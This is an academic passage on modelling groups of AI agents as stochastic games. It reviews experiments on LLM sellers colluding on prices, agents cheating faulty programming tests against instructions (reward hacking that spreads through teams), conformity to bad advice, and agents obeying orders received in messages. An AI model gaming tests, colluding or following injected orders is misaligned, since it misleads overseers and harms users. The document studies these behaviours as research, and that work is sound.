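An experiment can show the effect of one entry of the tuple by changing it and keeping the others fixed. This is hard with language models because they receive most of the tuple as text. Suppose a researcher adds advice about long-term profit to a seller's prompt. The advice is an observation because the seller reads it, but a modeller could also record it as a new reward because it tells the seller what to aim for. A modeller who treats the prompt as part of the agent would say that the policy has changed.

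### Rewards, prompts and actions

In the pricing test of Huang and colleagues, three sellers compete for ten rounds and can message one another. Collusion was the outcome in 1 of 5 runs with a basic prompt, none of 5 when the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns, and 3 of 5 when it added a patient, reward-seeking personality. Even the largest difference, 0 against 3, is weak evidence. If those two prompts had the same effect and three of their ten runs ended in collusion, all three would come from the same prompt one time in six.

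The experiment changed only the prompts, and it is unclear which entry of the tuple this altered. If the two longer prompts made the sellers more patient, theory loosely predicts more collusion under both, because patient sellers can sustain high prices more easily. Collusion increased under only one of them. Sellers could exchange messages in every condition, so the experiment doesn't show whether they needed to communicate to collude.

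Huang and colleagues also define collusion formally, and their experiment measures something else. The definition has two conditions. Over an endless run, the sellers' average total profit must exceed what they could earn in any competitive equilibrium. And the sellers' policies must form a Nash equilibrium when future profits are discounted. The experiment instead uses the indicator described earlier: prices that rise, or sale prices that stay at 15 or above. The two can disagree in either direction:

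- Patient sellers who always charge 14, and would all drop to their cost of 10 for good if anyone undercut, satisfy the definition but not the indicator.
- Sellers who always charge 16 and ignore one another's prices satisfy the indicator but not the definition, because any of them would gain by undercutting.

It is also odd to look for an upward trend if the sellers know which round is the last, because prices in the whole-number equilibrium described earlier start high and end low. To test the second condition directly, researchers could make one seller undercut once and see whether the others retaliate.

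Adding a fee to the queue for computing time is a cleaner change, because it alters only what an action costs. Three agents share one machine. Each needs it for 6 hours and later for another 4, but only 20 hours are cheap. They start in the order A, B, C. An agent that has just finished a stage goes to the back and may move one other agent to the front. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, but it never moved B forward. When moving another agent was free, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all the cheap hours. When it cost $80, A finished both stages and C only its first. Huang and colleagues don't say how many of the six trials had a fee, so we can't compare how often A moved C with and without one.

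The rules explain much of this behaviour. B was already next in line, so moving C up was the only favour from A that could have any effect. Without favours, the three agents' first stages take 18 of the 20 cheap hours. A second stage then costs $600, and each agent has only $500, so nobody finishes. At most two agents can finish, and both A and C do so when they form an alliance. Huang and colleagues count that outcome as a failure because B is shut out, but it completes as many jobs as the rules allow. The runs with a fee are harder to explain. Once A has finished, it has no reason to pay $80 to help C, so a far-sighted C would not have paid to help A.

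Another test changed the rewards and times attached to three steps of a project. Each agent could claim one step, and the project failed unless the agents had claimed all three within five rounds. When one step had a reward of 5, the others had a reward of 1, and all three took the same time, all three runs failed because agents waited for someone else to take the low-reward steps. Theory allows this outcome but doesn't predict how often it happens, and three runs are too few to give a good estimate.

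### What the agents observe

The clearest result in Huang and colleagues' conformity tests comes from a medical pipeline. One agent proposes a treatment that follows the guidelines, the next proposes a worse one, and two later agents check the plan and write the final version. In ten runs, the final plan never followed the bad advice. In ten more, the prompts of the last two agents described the bad adviser as highly experienced but included a warning that authorities can be wrong. The final plan then followed the bad advice every time. Only those two prompts differed, and chance can't plausibly explain a change from 0 to 10. The formal model still allows this behaviour, because experience is some evidence that advice is good and the tuple doesn't specify how much weight a policy should give it.

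In a second test, a moderator hears from ten agents and then chooses between two repairs for a faulty phone. Analysts favour the wrong repair and engineers the right one. Huang and colleagues varied which side had seven members and which repair the moderator favoured at the start, with four runs for each combination. When the moderator initially favoured the right repair and faced seven analysts, it chose the wrong one in all four runs. With seven engineers and a moderator that initially favoured the wrong repair, it switched to the right one in three of four. Huang and colleagues count both results as conformity, although in the second case the majority was right and the moderator may simply have been persuaded. Some of the percentages they report don't fit their sample size, such as 72.5% of 16 outputs, so the counts of final choices are more reliable.

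A third test had only one condition. Seven agents searched popular sources for a false news story, three checked it carefully, and a summariser gave the verdict, which was wrong in six of ten runs. Because the test varied neither the size of the majority nor the apparent authority of its sources, it cannot show which of them misled the summariser.

A bargaining test by Huang and colleagues comes closer to changing the observation map itself, by varying how much a supplier knew about a purchaser. As we would expect from theory, the supplier's share of the possible gain was highest when it knew the purchaser's maximum price (56% in one version of the test and 68% in the other). But a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry lowered the supplier's share in one version and raised it in the other.

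Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used much larger samples: 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. In most conditions, agents could also read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. In one experiment, the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and each further condition made a single edit:

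| What the agents read | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| The full record | 81 of 84 |
| The record without "accepted" and "rejected" labels | 74 of 84 |
| The record without the sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 68 of 84 |
| The full record plus an honest agent's note giving up on the task | 78 of 84 |

In another experiment, agents could see a cheat that had been accepted. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. These agents all ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat, so the effect depends on the policy.

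Edits like these are about as close as anyone has come to changing only one observation. They don't alter the tests, but they may alter what agents believe about the reward. A modeller can represent this by including the true grading rule in the state and hiding it from the agents. An "accepted" label is then evidence that cheating is rewarded, and the model correctly predicts that the label increases cheating. The model less easily explains why 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. Vaid suggests that the record also showed agents how to cheat.

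In one of Vaid's comparisons, 30 of 68 agents who worked alone and read the sentence about acceptance cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who worked in teams and didn't read it. Because the groups differed in both ways, this comparison can't separate the effect of the sentence from the effect of working alone.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test that changes only how the agents' observations are related. Groups of nine agents choose between resources A and B, and a group completes all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents request A and at least two request B. Each agent's prompt contains an arbitrary number, which is the same for all nine members of a group in one condition and different for each member in the other. Across all groups, the two conditions use the same set of prompts. Agents requested A 158 times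 out of 216 when the numbers differed and 160 times when they matched, but the mix of requests within the groups with different numbers let nine of those 24 groups complete every job. As with the three observers and their dirty window, each agent's own observation probabilities are the same in both conditions, so only a joint probability can represent the change.

### Links and messages

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, Vaid made one agent always cheat and 64 always act honestly, leaving 191 free to choose. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Contagion may not explain this gap, because Vaid assigned only the first cheater. For most agents with a cheating neighbour, that neighbour had chosen to cheat, perhaps for a reason that affected both of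 them.

In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of the free agents cheated where the honest agents stayed silent. The graph shows that only six agents in each network, about 3% of those free to choose, could have seen that cheat, so most of the early cheating had another source. A follow-up experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail was one such source. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

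Vaid assigned the shape of the graph. Half the designs used clustered networks, in which an agent's neighbours were also linked to one another, and the other half used random links. Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones. A difference in this direction is expected because information crosses a random network in fewer steps, but Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect it. Warnings from honest agents had a clearer effect. After three rounds, cheating was at 12% with warnings and 30% without them. On a second programming problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the kind of graph does not by itself determine whether cheating spreads.

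In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied 77 scenarios in which agents each serve a different user and share a limited resource. Only some teams could exchange messages, so comparing them with the others comes close to changing only the communication links. When Claude Opus 5 agents shared a computing budget, messages raised the value of their completed work from 7% to 30% of the optimum. When they booked urgent appointments at a clinic, messages lowered the success rate from 81.0% to 69.5%.

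Messages that carry no penalty can't lower the best result a group could reach, because its members could ignore them. The clinic result therefore reflects the policies these agents actually followed. The silent agents could read shared patient notes, so they still had an indirect way to communicate.

In another of the environments, the timing of messages mattered more than their content. Agents arranged a joint order or booking, and one user had a special request. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed episodes, but had it in context in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the block, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns, compared with 45.5% without it. A modeller who had written down the order of events within a step could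 have predicted this problem, because a message that arrives after an action can't affect it.

### The number of agents and their roles

It is almost impossible to change the number of agents and nothing else. Paliskara and colleagues compared their teams with a single coordinator. With Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64% of the optimum on the shared budget, and the team with messages reached 30%. But the coordinator reads every user's request and works for all of them, so the information and the objectives change too. Theory predicts that the coordinator can do at least as well as the team, because one agent with everyone's information could in principle do whatever the team does, but it doesn't predict the size of the difference. In the larger teams, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, though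 the larger teams also had different jobs and budgets.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models and about 30 runs per condition. In one task, each had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals can't both be met, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis and the budget covers treatment for only 14.

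The teams' software caught fewer cases than the single agents' did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with two other models, and 5 or less with the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Nothing in the tuple predicts this reversal. The comparison also changes the number of agents, their roles, their tools and their links at once. The instructions don't specify how to weigh the two goals, so they don't define a single reward, and some of the gap may reflect a different choice between safety and cost.

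Srinivasan and colleagues then tried smaller changes to the team. Adding a group chat, or having agents review one another's work, did not reliably close the gap. Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, worked better, and combining this with a written safety specification worked best. The programmer's role and permitted actions both changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new role alone would have been enough.

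The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each agent leaves a problem to the others. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams across the five models. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers statistically adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they observed those three behaviours rather than assigning them.

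Vaid comes closest to varying only the number of agents. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the broadest comparison, testing 260 configurations across six benchmarks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that never talk to one another, agents that all talk to one another, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. They kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same throughout. On financial analysis, the success rate rose from 0.349 with a single agent to 0.631 with a coordinated team, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task in the video game Minecraft, it fell from 0.568 with a single agent to 0.170 with agents that never talked, a relative loss of 70.0%.

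A researcher who adds agents to a team must either give each agent fewer steps or increase the team's total number of steps.

The tuple helps explain why the two tasks differ. In the Minecraft task, all agents can see the inventory and look up the recipe immediately, so a second observer adds no information. In financial analysis, agents can read different sources at the same time. But this explanation was made after the results were known. Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to their results to make predictions. It identifies the best arrangement for 87% of configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random guess. It explains only about 37% of the variation in success rates, and predicts those rates poorly on a benchmark that wasn't used to fit it. Its most robust pattern is that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well.

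### Memory and partial observation

MASBench, the benchmark by Chu and colleagues, has 600 tasks for teams of two to eight agents. Their main experiments vary memory, the choice of whom to write to, and the format of messages. Every agent's view stays partial in these experiments, so they don't measure how much partial observation hurts a team's performance.

In one task, five agents with private calendars look for a meeting time that suits everyone. Teams running the model Qwen-Plus succeeded in 13.5% of cases without a structured memory, 40% with one, and 63.5% when they also followed a fixed procedure for proposing times and voting. However, in the memory condition the software also worked out each agent's free slots from its calendar, so it did not test memory alone. There was still some improvement in a separate test that only carried information from round to round.

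In the grid game, the conditions build on one another more cleanly. These are the scores for Qwen-Plus, out of 100:

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| No memory and no messages | 38.7 |
| Memory | 53.4 |
| Memory, and messages to a random teammate | 53.2 |
| Memory, and messages only when useful, to a chosen teammate | 59.8 |
| The same, with a fixed message format | 62.1 |

These results fit the theoretical prediction that memory and free messages can't reduce the best possible score, but theory doesn't predict that messages to random teammates would be worthless. The third and fourth rows permit the same links and differ only in how the agents use them, so a communication graph that records only permitted links would be the same for both.

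Agents also made poor use of information they already had. In one run, an agent carrying sand could see that a warehouse had no room for it, but a teammate had earlier reported that there was room. The agent attributed the conflict to a display delay, trusted the older message and failed to unload. An agent that updated its beliefs correctly would have relied on what it could see.

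## Which features of real groups fit only after the model is enlarged?

In a plain POSG, all agents act at every step, the list of agents never changes, each policy stays fixed, and everyone knows the tuple. Many real groups break at least one of these conditions. A modeller can usually describe them by adding to the state, the actions or the observations, but this enlarges the model, and some additions leave part of the problem unsolved.

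### Taking turns

Chess players take turns, but in a POSG both players have to act at every step. A modeller can fix this by giving the waiting player only one legal action, which does nothing. Kovařík and colleagues build turn-taking into their version of the model with a *player function*, which gives the set of agents that act in each state. The player function also covers actions that take different amounts of time. If a robot needs three steps to lift a box, it is inactive for the last two, and the state has to include how many steps remain.

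*Agent Environment Cycle Games* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model in which exactly one agent acts at a time and a rule, possibly random, picks the next one. It also shows how to rewrite any POSG in this form. The agents choose one after another without seeing one another's choices, and an extra step then applies all the choices at once. The state has to store the choices, so ten agents with five actions each multiply the number of states by 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million.

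The model was developed after a bug was found in Cleanup, a popular test game where agents clear waste from a river with beams that stop at the first dirty tile. Researchers treated the agents as acting simultaneously, and for years nobody noticed that the program fired the beams in a fixed order. In one position, the agent that fired first cleared the near tile, which let the other agent's beam reach the far one. If the two agents swapped places in the firing order, the far tile stayed dirty.

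Terry and colleagues also convert their turn-based games into POSGs. They add whose turn it is to the state and ignore the other agents' actions. The conversion can give agents extra information, because an agent in a POSG receives an observation at every step, not only on its turn, and so can count the steps.

Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2015), in *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games*, give an example in which knowing the time helps a player. A coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether she went first, and wins 1 if she is right. If the players can't tell who went first, each wins half the time. But if one guesses at time 1 and the other at time 2, a player with a clock always wins. Having both guess at the same time would hide the order, unless the second player may guess only when the first was right, in which case they can't guess together.

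A random delay makes it harder to infer the order of play from the clock. Suppose the first player guesses at a random time from 1 to 100 and the second player guesses one step later. A player can then tell the order from the clock only if the first guess comes at time 1 or time 100, which has probability 2%. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that random delays can make this leak as small as desired in any game, but that some games would need impossibly long delays.

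### What a game tree leaves out

A game tree has *consistent timing* if we can assign a time to every move so that later moves have later times and situations that a player can't tell apart have the same time. The coin-toss game doesn't have consistent timing. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every POSG that is certain to end unrolls into a tree with perfect recall and consistent timing, and that every such tree comes from some POSG. The excluded trees require players to forget things or to have no sense of time, so a modeller who uses only POSGs can still represent every game that people with memories and clocks could play.

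A modeller can turn such a tree into a POSG by using its positions as the states. At each step, a player observes either "not your turn" or the name of the current information set, which is the set of positions the player can't tell apart. Perfect recall ensures that the player learns nothing extra by remembering earlier names, and consistent timing ensures that the player learns nothing extra by counting steps. If some moves are more than one unit of time apart, the modeller fills the gap with dummy moves.

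Converting a POSG to a traditional tree loses information, because the tree describes what a player knows only at that player's turns. In *Problems with the EFG formalism*, Kovarik and Lisy (2019) compare a literal reading of the tree to a game in which a player enters the room for each turn, hears from a referee what has happened, acts and leaves. The same tree can describe a poker player who sees a bet immediately and one who hears about it just before acting. Both have the same strategies available, but only the first can think about the bet during the opponent's turn.

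The tree also doesn't show which information is public, such as a card that a dealer turns face up. Kovařík and colleagues keep this information by separating public observations from private ones. Merging the two gives an ordinary POSG in which players can do the same things. Solvers can use the split to divide a game into parts according to what is public and treat the parts mostly separately, as strong poker programs do. Recovering the split from the tree is difficult. For one line of play in limit Texas hold'em, the best earlier method found five public states where a reader would expect twelve.

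### Agents that come and go

*Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Soh and Doshi, 2023) distinguishes groups whose agents, tasks or types of agent can change during a run. Firefighting robots, for example, leave when they run out of suppressant, and a damaged robot may never return. The tuple has a fixed set of agents, and adding an agent changes almost every other entry, because the joint actions, transitions, links and rewards depend on that set. Real systems often have a milder version of this problem. In an example from *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), a server that sends personalised information has to add each new client to its distribution lists.

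The usual solution is to list every agent that could ever take part and mark some of them as absent. An absent agent observes only that it is absent, and its actions have no effect. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng et al., 2021) explains that an ordinary Dec-POMDP can then represent a team whose members may drop out early. It can also represent an agent that sacrifices itself for the team, because the absent agent still receives the shared reward that its teammates earn later.

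However, the placeholders make learning harder. Cohen and colleagues trained a neural network to average up to ten numbers, with a fixed value in place of any that were missing. The network needed more examples when more numbers could be missing. A network that processed only the numbers present learned much faster.

Each agent also has to work out which of the others are present. In *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, Eck, Shah and colleagues (2019) calculate that a present-or-absent variable for each of 40 neighbours would multiply the number of states by 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. Their planner instead predicts the actions of a sample of neighbours and assumes that the rest act in the same proportions. With 50 neighbours, it needs a sample of 34 to estimate the share taking a given action to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and 18 to estimate it to within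 0.2. This works when the effect of an action on the environment depends only on how many agents of each kind take it.

Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, use a tuple designed for open teams. It has a fixed population, from which a changing *coalition* is active at each step. A single rule,

φ(s′, **o**′, I′ | **a**, s, I),

gives the probability of the next state s′, observations **o**′ and coalition I′ after the current coalition I takes joint action **a** in state s. The state also lists the tasks that are present, and an agent can choose to work on a task only while it is there.

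This differs from using an "absent" status because it changes what agents know. Nothing is added to an agent's history while it is away, so unless it observes the time when it returns, it can't tell how long it was gone. An agent that observes "absent" at every step can count the steps. Kovařík and colleagues' result about consistent timing assumes that agents can count every step, so it isn't guaranteed to hold here.

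Both approaches need a list of every agent that might ever join, which can become very long if agents can create others. If a run starts with one agent and every agent can create another at each step, there may be 1,024 agents after 10 steps and more than a million after 20. Without a horizon, the number of agents may have no maximum, so a modeller who wants a finite list has to cut it off at an arbitrary number. An infinite list avoids the cutoff, but Nash's theorem for finite games then no longer guarantees an equilibrium.

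### Learning as one long policy

In Huang and colleagues' model, learning happens outside the tuple. After each run, or *episode*, an update rule replaces the agents' policies with new ones. The tuple and the initial policies therefore determine the probabilities for the first episode only.

A modeller can include learning in the model by joining the episodes into one long run. The environment resets at the end of each episode, but the agents keep their histories. A learning agent then has one fixed policy, under which its actions in the current episode depend on the earlier ones.

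Suppose each round of the three sellers' market is an episode, and a seller charges 20 until someone undercuts it and 10 from then on. We can describe this same behaviour as learning to charge less, if we look at each episode separately, or as carrying out the threat described earlier, if we look at the whole run. The theoretical prediction also depends on where the modeller divides the run into episodes, because 20 can be an equilibrium price in an endless run if the sellers are patient, but not in a single round.

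An agent that learns only from its own history fits the model without enlargement. Huang and colleagues' update rule also uses the true states and every agent's actions, which the learning agent may never observe. To include such a rule, the modeller can make the agent's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) part of the state and let the transition rule update them.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) adds the parameters of all agents but one to the state. The remaining agent faces a single-agent POMDP in which those parameters are hidden. It remembers many episodes, so it can take into account how its actions affect what the others learn. Because the others update their parameters after a batch of games played in parallel, the state has to contain every game in the batch. Agents trained this way learned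 to cooperate in standard social dilemmas, where independent learners usually end up worse off. The reduction to one agent requires the others' learning rules to stay constant, so it doesn't cover two agents that each anticipate the other's learning.

Joining episodes also makes exact planning much harder. With two possible observations, a policy tree grows from 7 nodes for one three-step episode to more than a billion for ten such episodes joined together.

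### Agents that disagree about the game

Agents may not know one another's rewards or options. John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III*, published from 1967, provides the standard way to represent this. Each agent has a *type*, which contains all the private information relevant to its decisions. The modeller can treat the types as drawn at random at the start, with each agent seeing only its own.

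Suppose again that each of the two nodes on the broadcast channel gets a reward of 1 for sending alone, −1 for a collision and 0 for waiting. The second node may instead be of an insistent type that gets 0.5 from a collision, so it always sends. The first node assigns probability p to this type and expects a second node of the ordinary type to wait. Its expected reward from sending is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, so it should send if p is below 1/2. A POSG can represent this uncertainty by including the second node's type in the state and letting only that node observe it, but this enlarges the state space. With ten nodes and three possible types for each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as many states.

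A POSG has only one distribution over starting states, so the agents' beliefs must all follow from it. Harsanyi makes the same assumption, which he calls consistency, in most of the work. The assumption fails if two nodes with the same evidence assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to the channel being faulty. The modeller could give each node its own starting distribution, but would still need to choose one distribution to calculate what actually happens.

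Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, points out that analysts informally assume that the players know the enlarged game, including all its possible types. Modeling players who disagree about that game would require a still larger one.

An *interactive POMDP* describes the situation from one agent's point of view. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; framework first published in 2005), an agent has beliefs about both the state and the other agent. It may be unsure what the other agent wants and believes, and even how the other agent thinks the environment works. The other agent may also have beliefs about the first agent, so beliefs can nest without end.

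Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to make the problem computable. A level-0 agent treats the other's actions as random noise in the environment, and a level-1 agent may model the other as level 0. Each higher level can also use models from the level below. Suppose a level-0 node on the channel assumes that the other sends with probability 0.3. Sending then earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, so the node sends. A level-1 node waits if it expects the other to send, and a level-2 node sends if it expects the other to wait. A level-2 node does well against a level-1 node, but two level-2 nodes collide and two level-1 nodes leave the channel idle.

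If an agent considers M models at each of l levels, it has to solve about Mˡ POMDPs, or 1,000 for ten models and three levels. However many levels it uses, it may still mispredict an opponent that reasons more deeply. Interactive POMDPs don't require the agents to be in equilibrium, since each agent chooses its best reply to what it expects the others to do. But a modeller who wants to predict the whole group needs an outside description of the environment and a model of every agent.

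### Messages in ordinary language

Formally, a message in English is another observation, but the number of possible messages is a difficulty. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 pieces. The modeller can sort them into classes such as "reports L" and "reports R", but this is safe only if the recipient reacts in the same way to every message in a class, and a language model may react differently to two paraphrases.

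The tuple also leaves out what messages mean. Kovarik and Lisy assume that observations have no meaning of their own, so a player who observes "Ugh!" learns only that the game is in one of the states that produce "Ugh!". When the observation is a message, those states depend on the sender's rule for choosing messages. Suppose the first of the three observers picks what it sees and writes "L" when it sees L. The second follows the message but was built by someone who used the opposite code, so it reads "L" as R. The two always pick differently, so the team earns 0. With a shared code, the links 1 → 2 and then 2 → 3 are worth 0.80.

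Language models already share a code because they learn from human text. But a message can give the recipient an instruction as well as information. C(1, 2, t) is 1 both when agent 1 may send a temperature reading and when it may send an order to abandon the task. In the framework of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, one agent's actions can't directly change another agent's beliefs or preferences, only what that other agent observes. A modeller can apply this to language models by treating the order as an observation and obedience to it as part of the recipient's policy. This is formally correct, but tests that never include such an order won't reveal that the recipient obeys it.

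A message can also affect an agent after the link that carried it has closed. For example, the recipient's software may save an order in a file that the agent rereads at every step. The modeller then has to include the file in the state.

Researchers have to vary a message's content while keeping the graph fixed to find out how the message affects a policy. Vaid did something similar by adding one line about an audit to the record that agents read. This reduced cheating by an amount that nobody could have predicted from any entry of the tuple.

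### Agents without a known reward

An agent may have a reward that it can't observe. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals a wallet and doesn't look inside. A POSG can represent this without change, because rewards aren't part of the local history.

An agent with no stable reward function is harder to model. In Huang and colleagues' pricing test, collusion varied between three prompts that specified the same payoffs, though the samples were too small to show that the sellers' goals changed. If each prompt did need its own reward function, knowing the function for one prompt would not help to predict behaviour under the next. Fitting a reward function to past behaviour isn't enough, since a reward that is always 0 makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour.

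Many results don't depend on the agents' rewards at all:

| Result | Needs the agents' rewards? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of each trajectory | no | the environment, the joint policy and the message rules |
| What each agent could have learned by a given step | no | the observation map, the links and any indirect channels |
| The best score the group could reach on the designer's objective | no | the environment and that objective |
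| Agreement by averaging | no | the update rule and the graph |
| No guaranteed joint attack if messages may be lost | no | the ways in which messages can fail |
| Dominated plans, Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria | yes | the environment |
| Sellers can sustain a price of 20 if δ is at least 2/3 | yes | what the sellers observe and how long the market lasts |

An agent with a known reward can also plan against one whose reward is unknown. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow for this with *subintentional* models, which predict another agent's actions without assuming it has beliefs or preferences. One such model assumes the other agent draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution, and another is a finite-state controller. If a rival has lowered its price after 8 of a seller's 10 price cuts, the seller can estimate the probability of that response at 0.8 and set its price accordingly.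 The estimate may become useless if someone changes the rival's prompt.

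## What if the agents are not separate from the world or from one another?

The tuple separates each agent from its environment, however many components a modeller adds. The agent's policy is not part of the environment's state, and the two affect each other only through observations, messages and actions. Most solution concepts also treat the agents' policies as separate choices. The first assumption looks doubtful for programs that run on the machines they control, and the second for programs that are copies of one another.

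### Agents inside the world they model

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei, the kind of agent the tuple describes, plays a video game that he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clear input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

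Suppose a program manages the cluster of computers it runs on. A hardware fault can then change the agent itself, and with the right permissions the agent can rewrite its own code. A modeller can try to represent this by including the program in the state, as with a learning agent's parameters. But if the state contains everything that determines the agent's next action, the transition rule gives the probability of that action, and there is no separate policy to choose. The model may accurately describe a physical process, but it has no "best policy" until someone decides which part of the process could have been different.

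An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world has the same difficulty. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that knows its own program can take $5 or $10. The program searches for a proof of a statement such as "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that the $5 is better, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it found a proof of that statement, it would take the $5 and get 5. The part about the $10 would also be true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the statement is provable. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

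The tuple avoids this problem because uᵢ(s, **a**) gives a reward for every joint action, including those that agent i will never take. But whoever specifies those rewards has to stand outside the world. Demski and Garrabrant write that anyone who can consider plugging different agents into a problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes. They add that people have no trouble taking the $10, so the puzzle is what a formal theory of choice is missing.

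An agent may also be too small to model the others exactly. If three agents each have 10 bits of memory, one of them would need 20 bits to record the exact contents of the other two's memories. An agent this small can't give a probability to every way the world might be, so the true one may not be among its hypotheses. Bayesian updating then loses many of its guarantees. The agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates may be badly wrong.

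An outside modeller can still run the agents' programs and record what they do. These problems matter more for predictions that rely on the agents' own reasoning, as equilibrium predictions usually do.

### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. When the other agent cooperates with probability q, an agent earns 3q on average by cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + q, whatever q is, so agents that choose separately both defect and earn 1 each.

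Now suppose both agents must use the same probability p of cooperating, though each makes its own random draw. Each then expects

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

This rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1, where both agents always cooperate and earn 3.

Sharing a policy doesn't always lead to full cooperation. If a lone defector earned 10 instead of 5, the average would be 1 + 8p − 6p², which is greatest at p = 2/3. Sharing a policy can also hurt. On the broadcast channel with both stores full, nodes with separate policies can agree that the first sends and the second waits. If both must send with the same probability p, and their observations don't distinguish them, a message gets through with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2.

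In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, each agent knows that the other is an exact copy in the same situation. They will act alike, though nobody forces them to. If an agent is less sure of the match and expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability s, whichever choice that is, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s. Cooperating is then better if s is above 5/7, or about 0.71. The main dispute is whether an agent should reason this way at all.

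### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that do reason this way. Such an agent has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which combines an environment with the agent's own policy, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs only about its environment. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and learns from both. If it suspects that the other agent is a copy of itself, its own cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

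The mutual information between an agent's own policy and its environment, under its initial beliefs, measures how far the agent links itself to the others. If two policies are equally likely and the agent is certain that the other agent is a copy of itself, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the agent regards its own policy and the other agent's as unrelated, the mutual information is 0, and the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

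One of their examples is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, so threats like those of the three sellers don't affect their choices. Each agent starts by assigning probability α to the other being its copy, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same list as its own. With these payoffs, an agent does better by cooperating once it is more than 50% sure that the other is a copy.

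Suppose α is 0.1. Half the policies on the list, weighted by probability, defect in the first round, a quarter defect in both of the first two rounds, and so on for the first few. The agents begin by defecting. Each matching defection makes a copy more likely, because independent policies would match less often. After k such rounds, the probability of a copy is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2⁻ᵏ),

which is 0.47 for k = 3 and 0.64 for k = 4. Both agents therefore cooperate from the fifth round on. But if a fifth of the list defects for as long as the other agent does, the probability never rises above 0.36, and they defect for ever. The initial beliefs decide the outcome.

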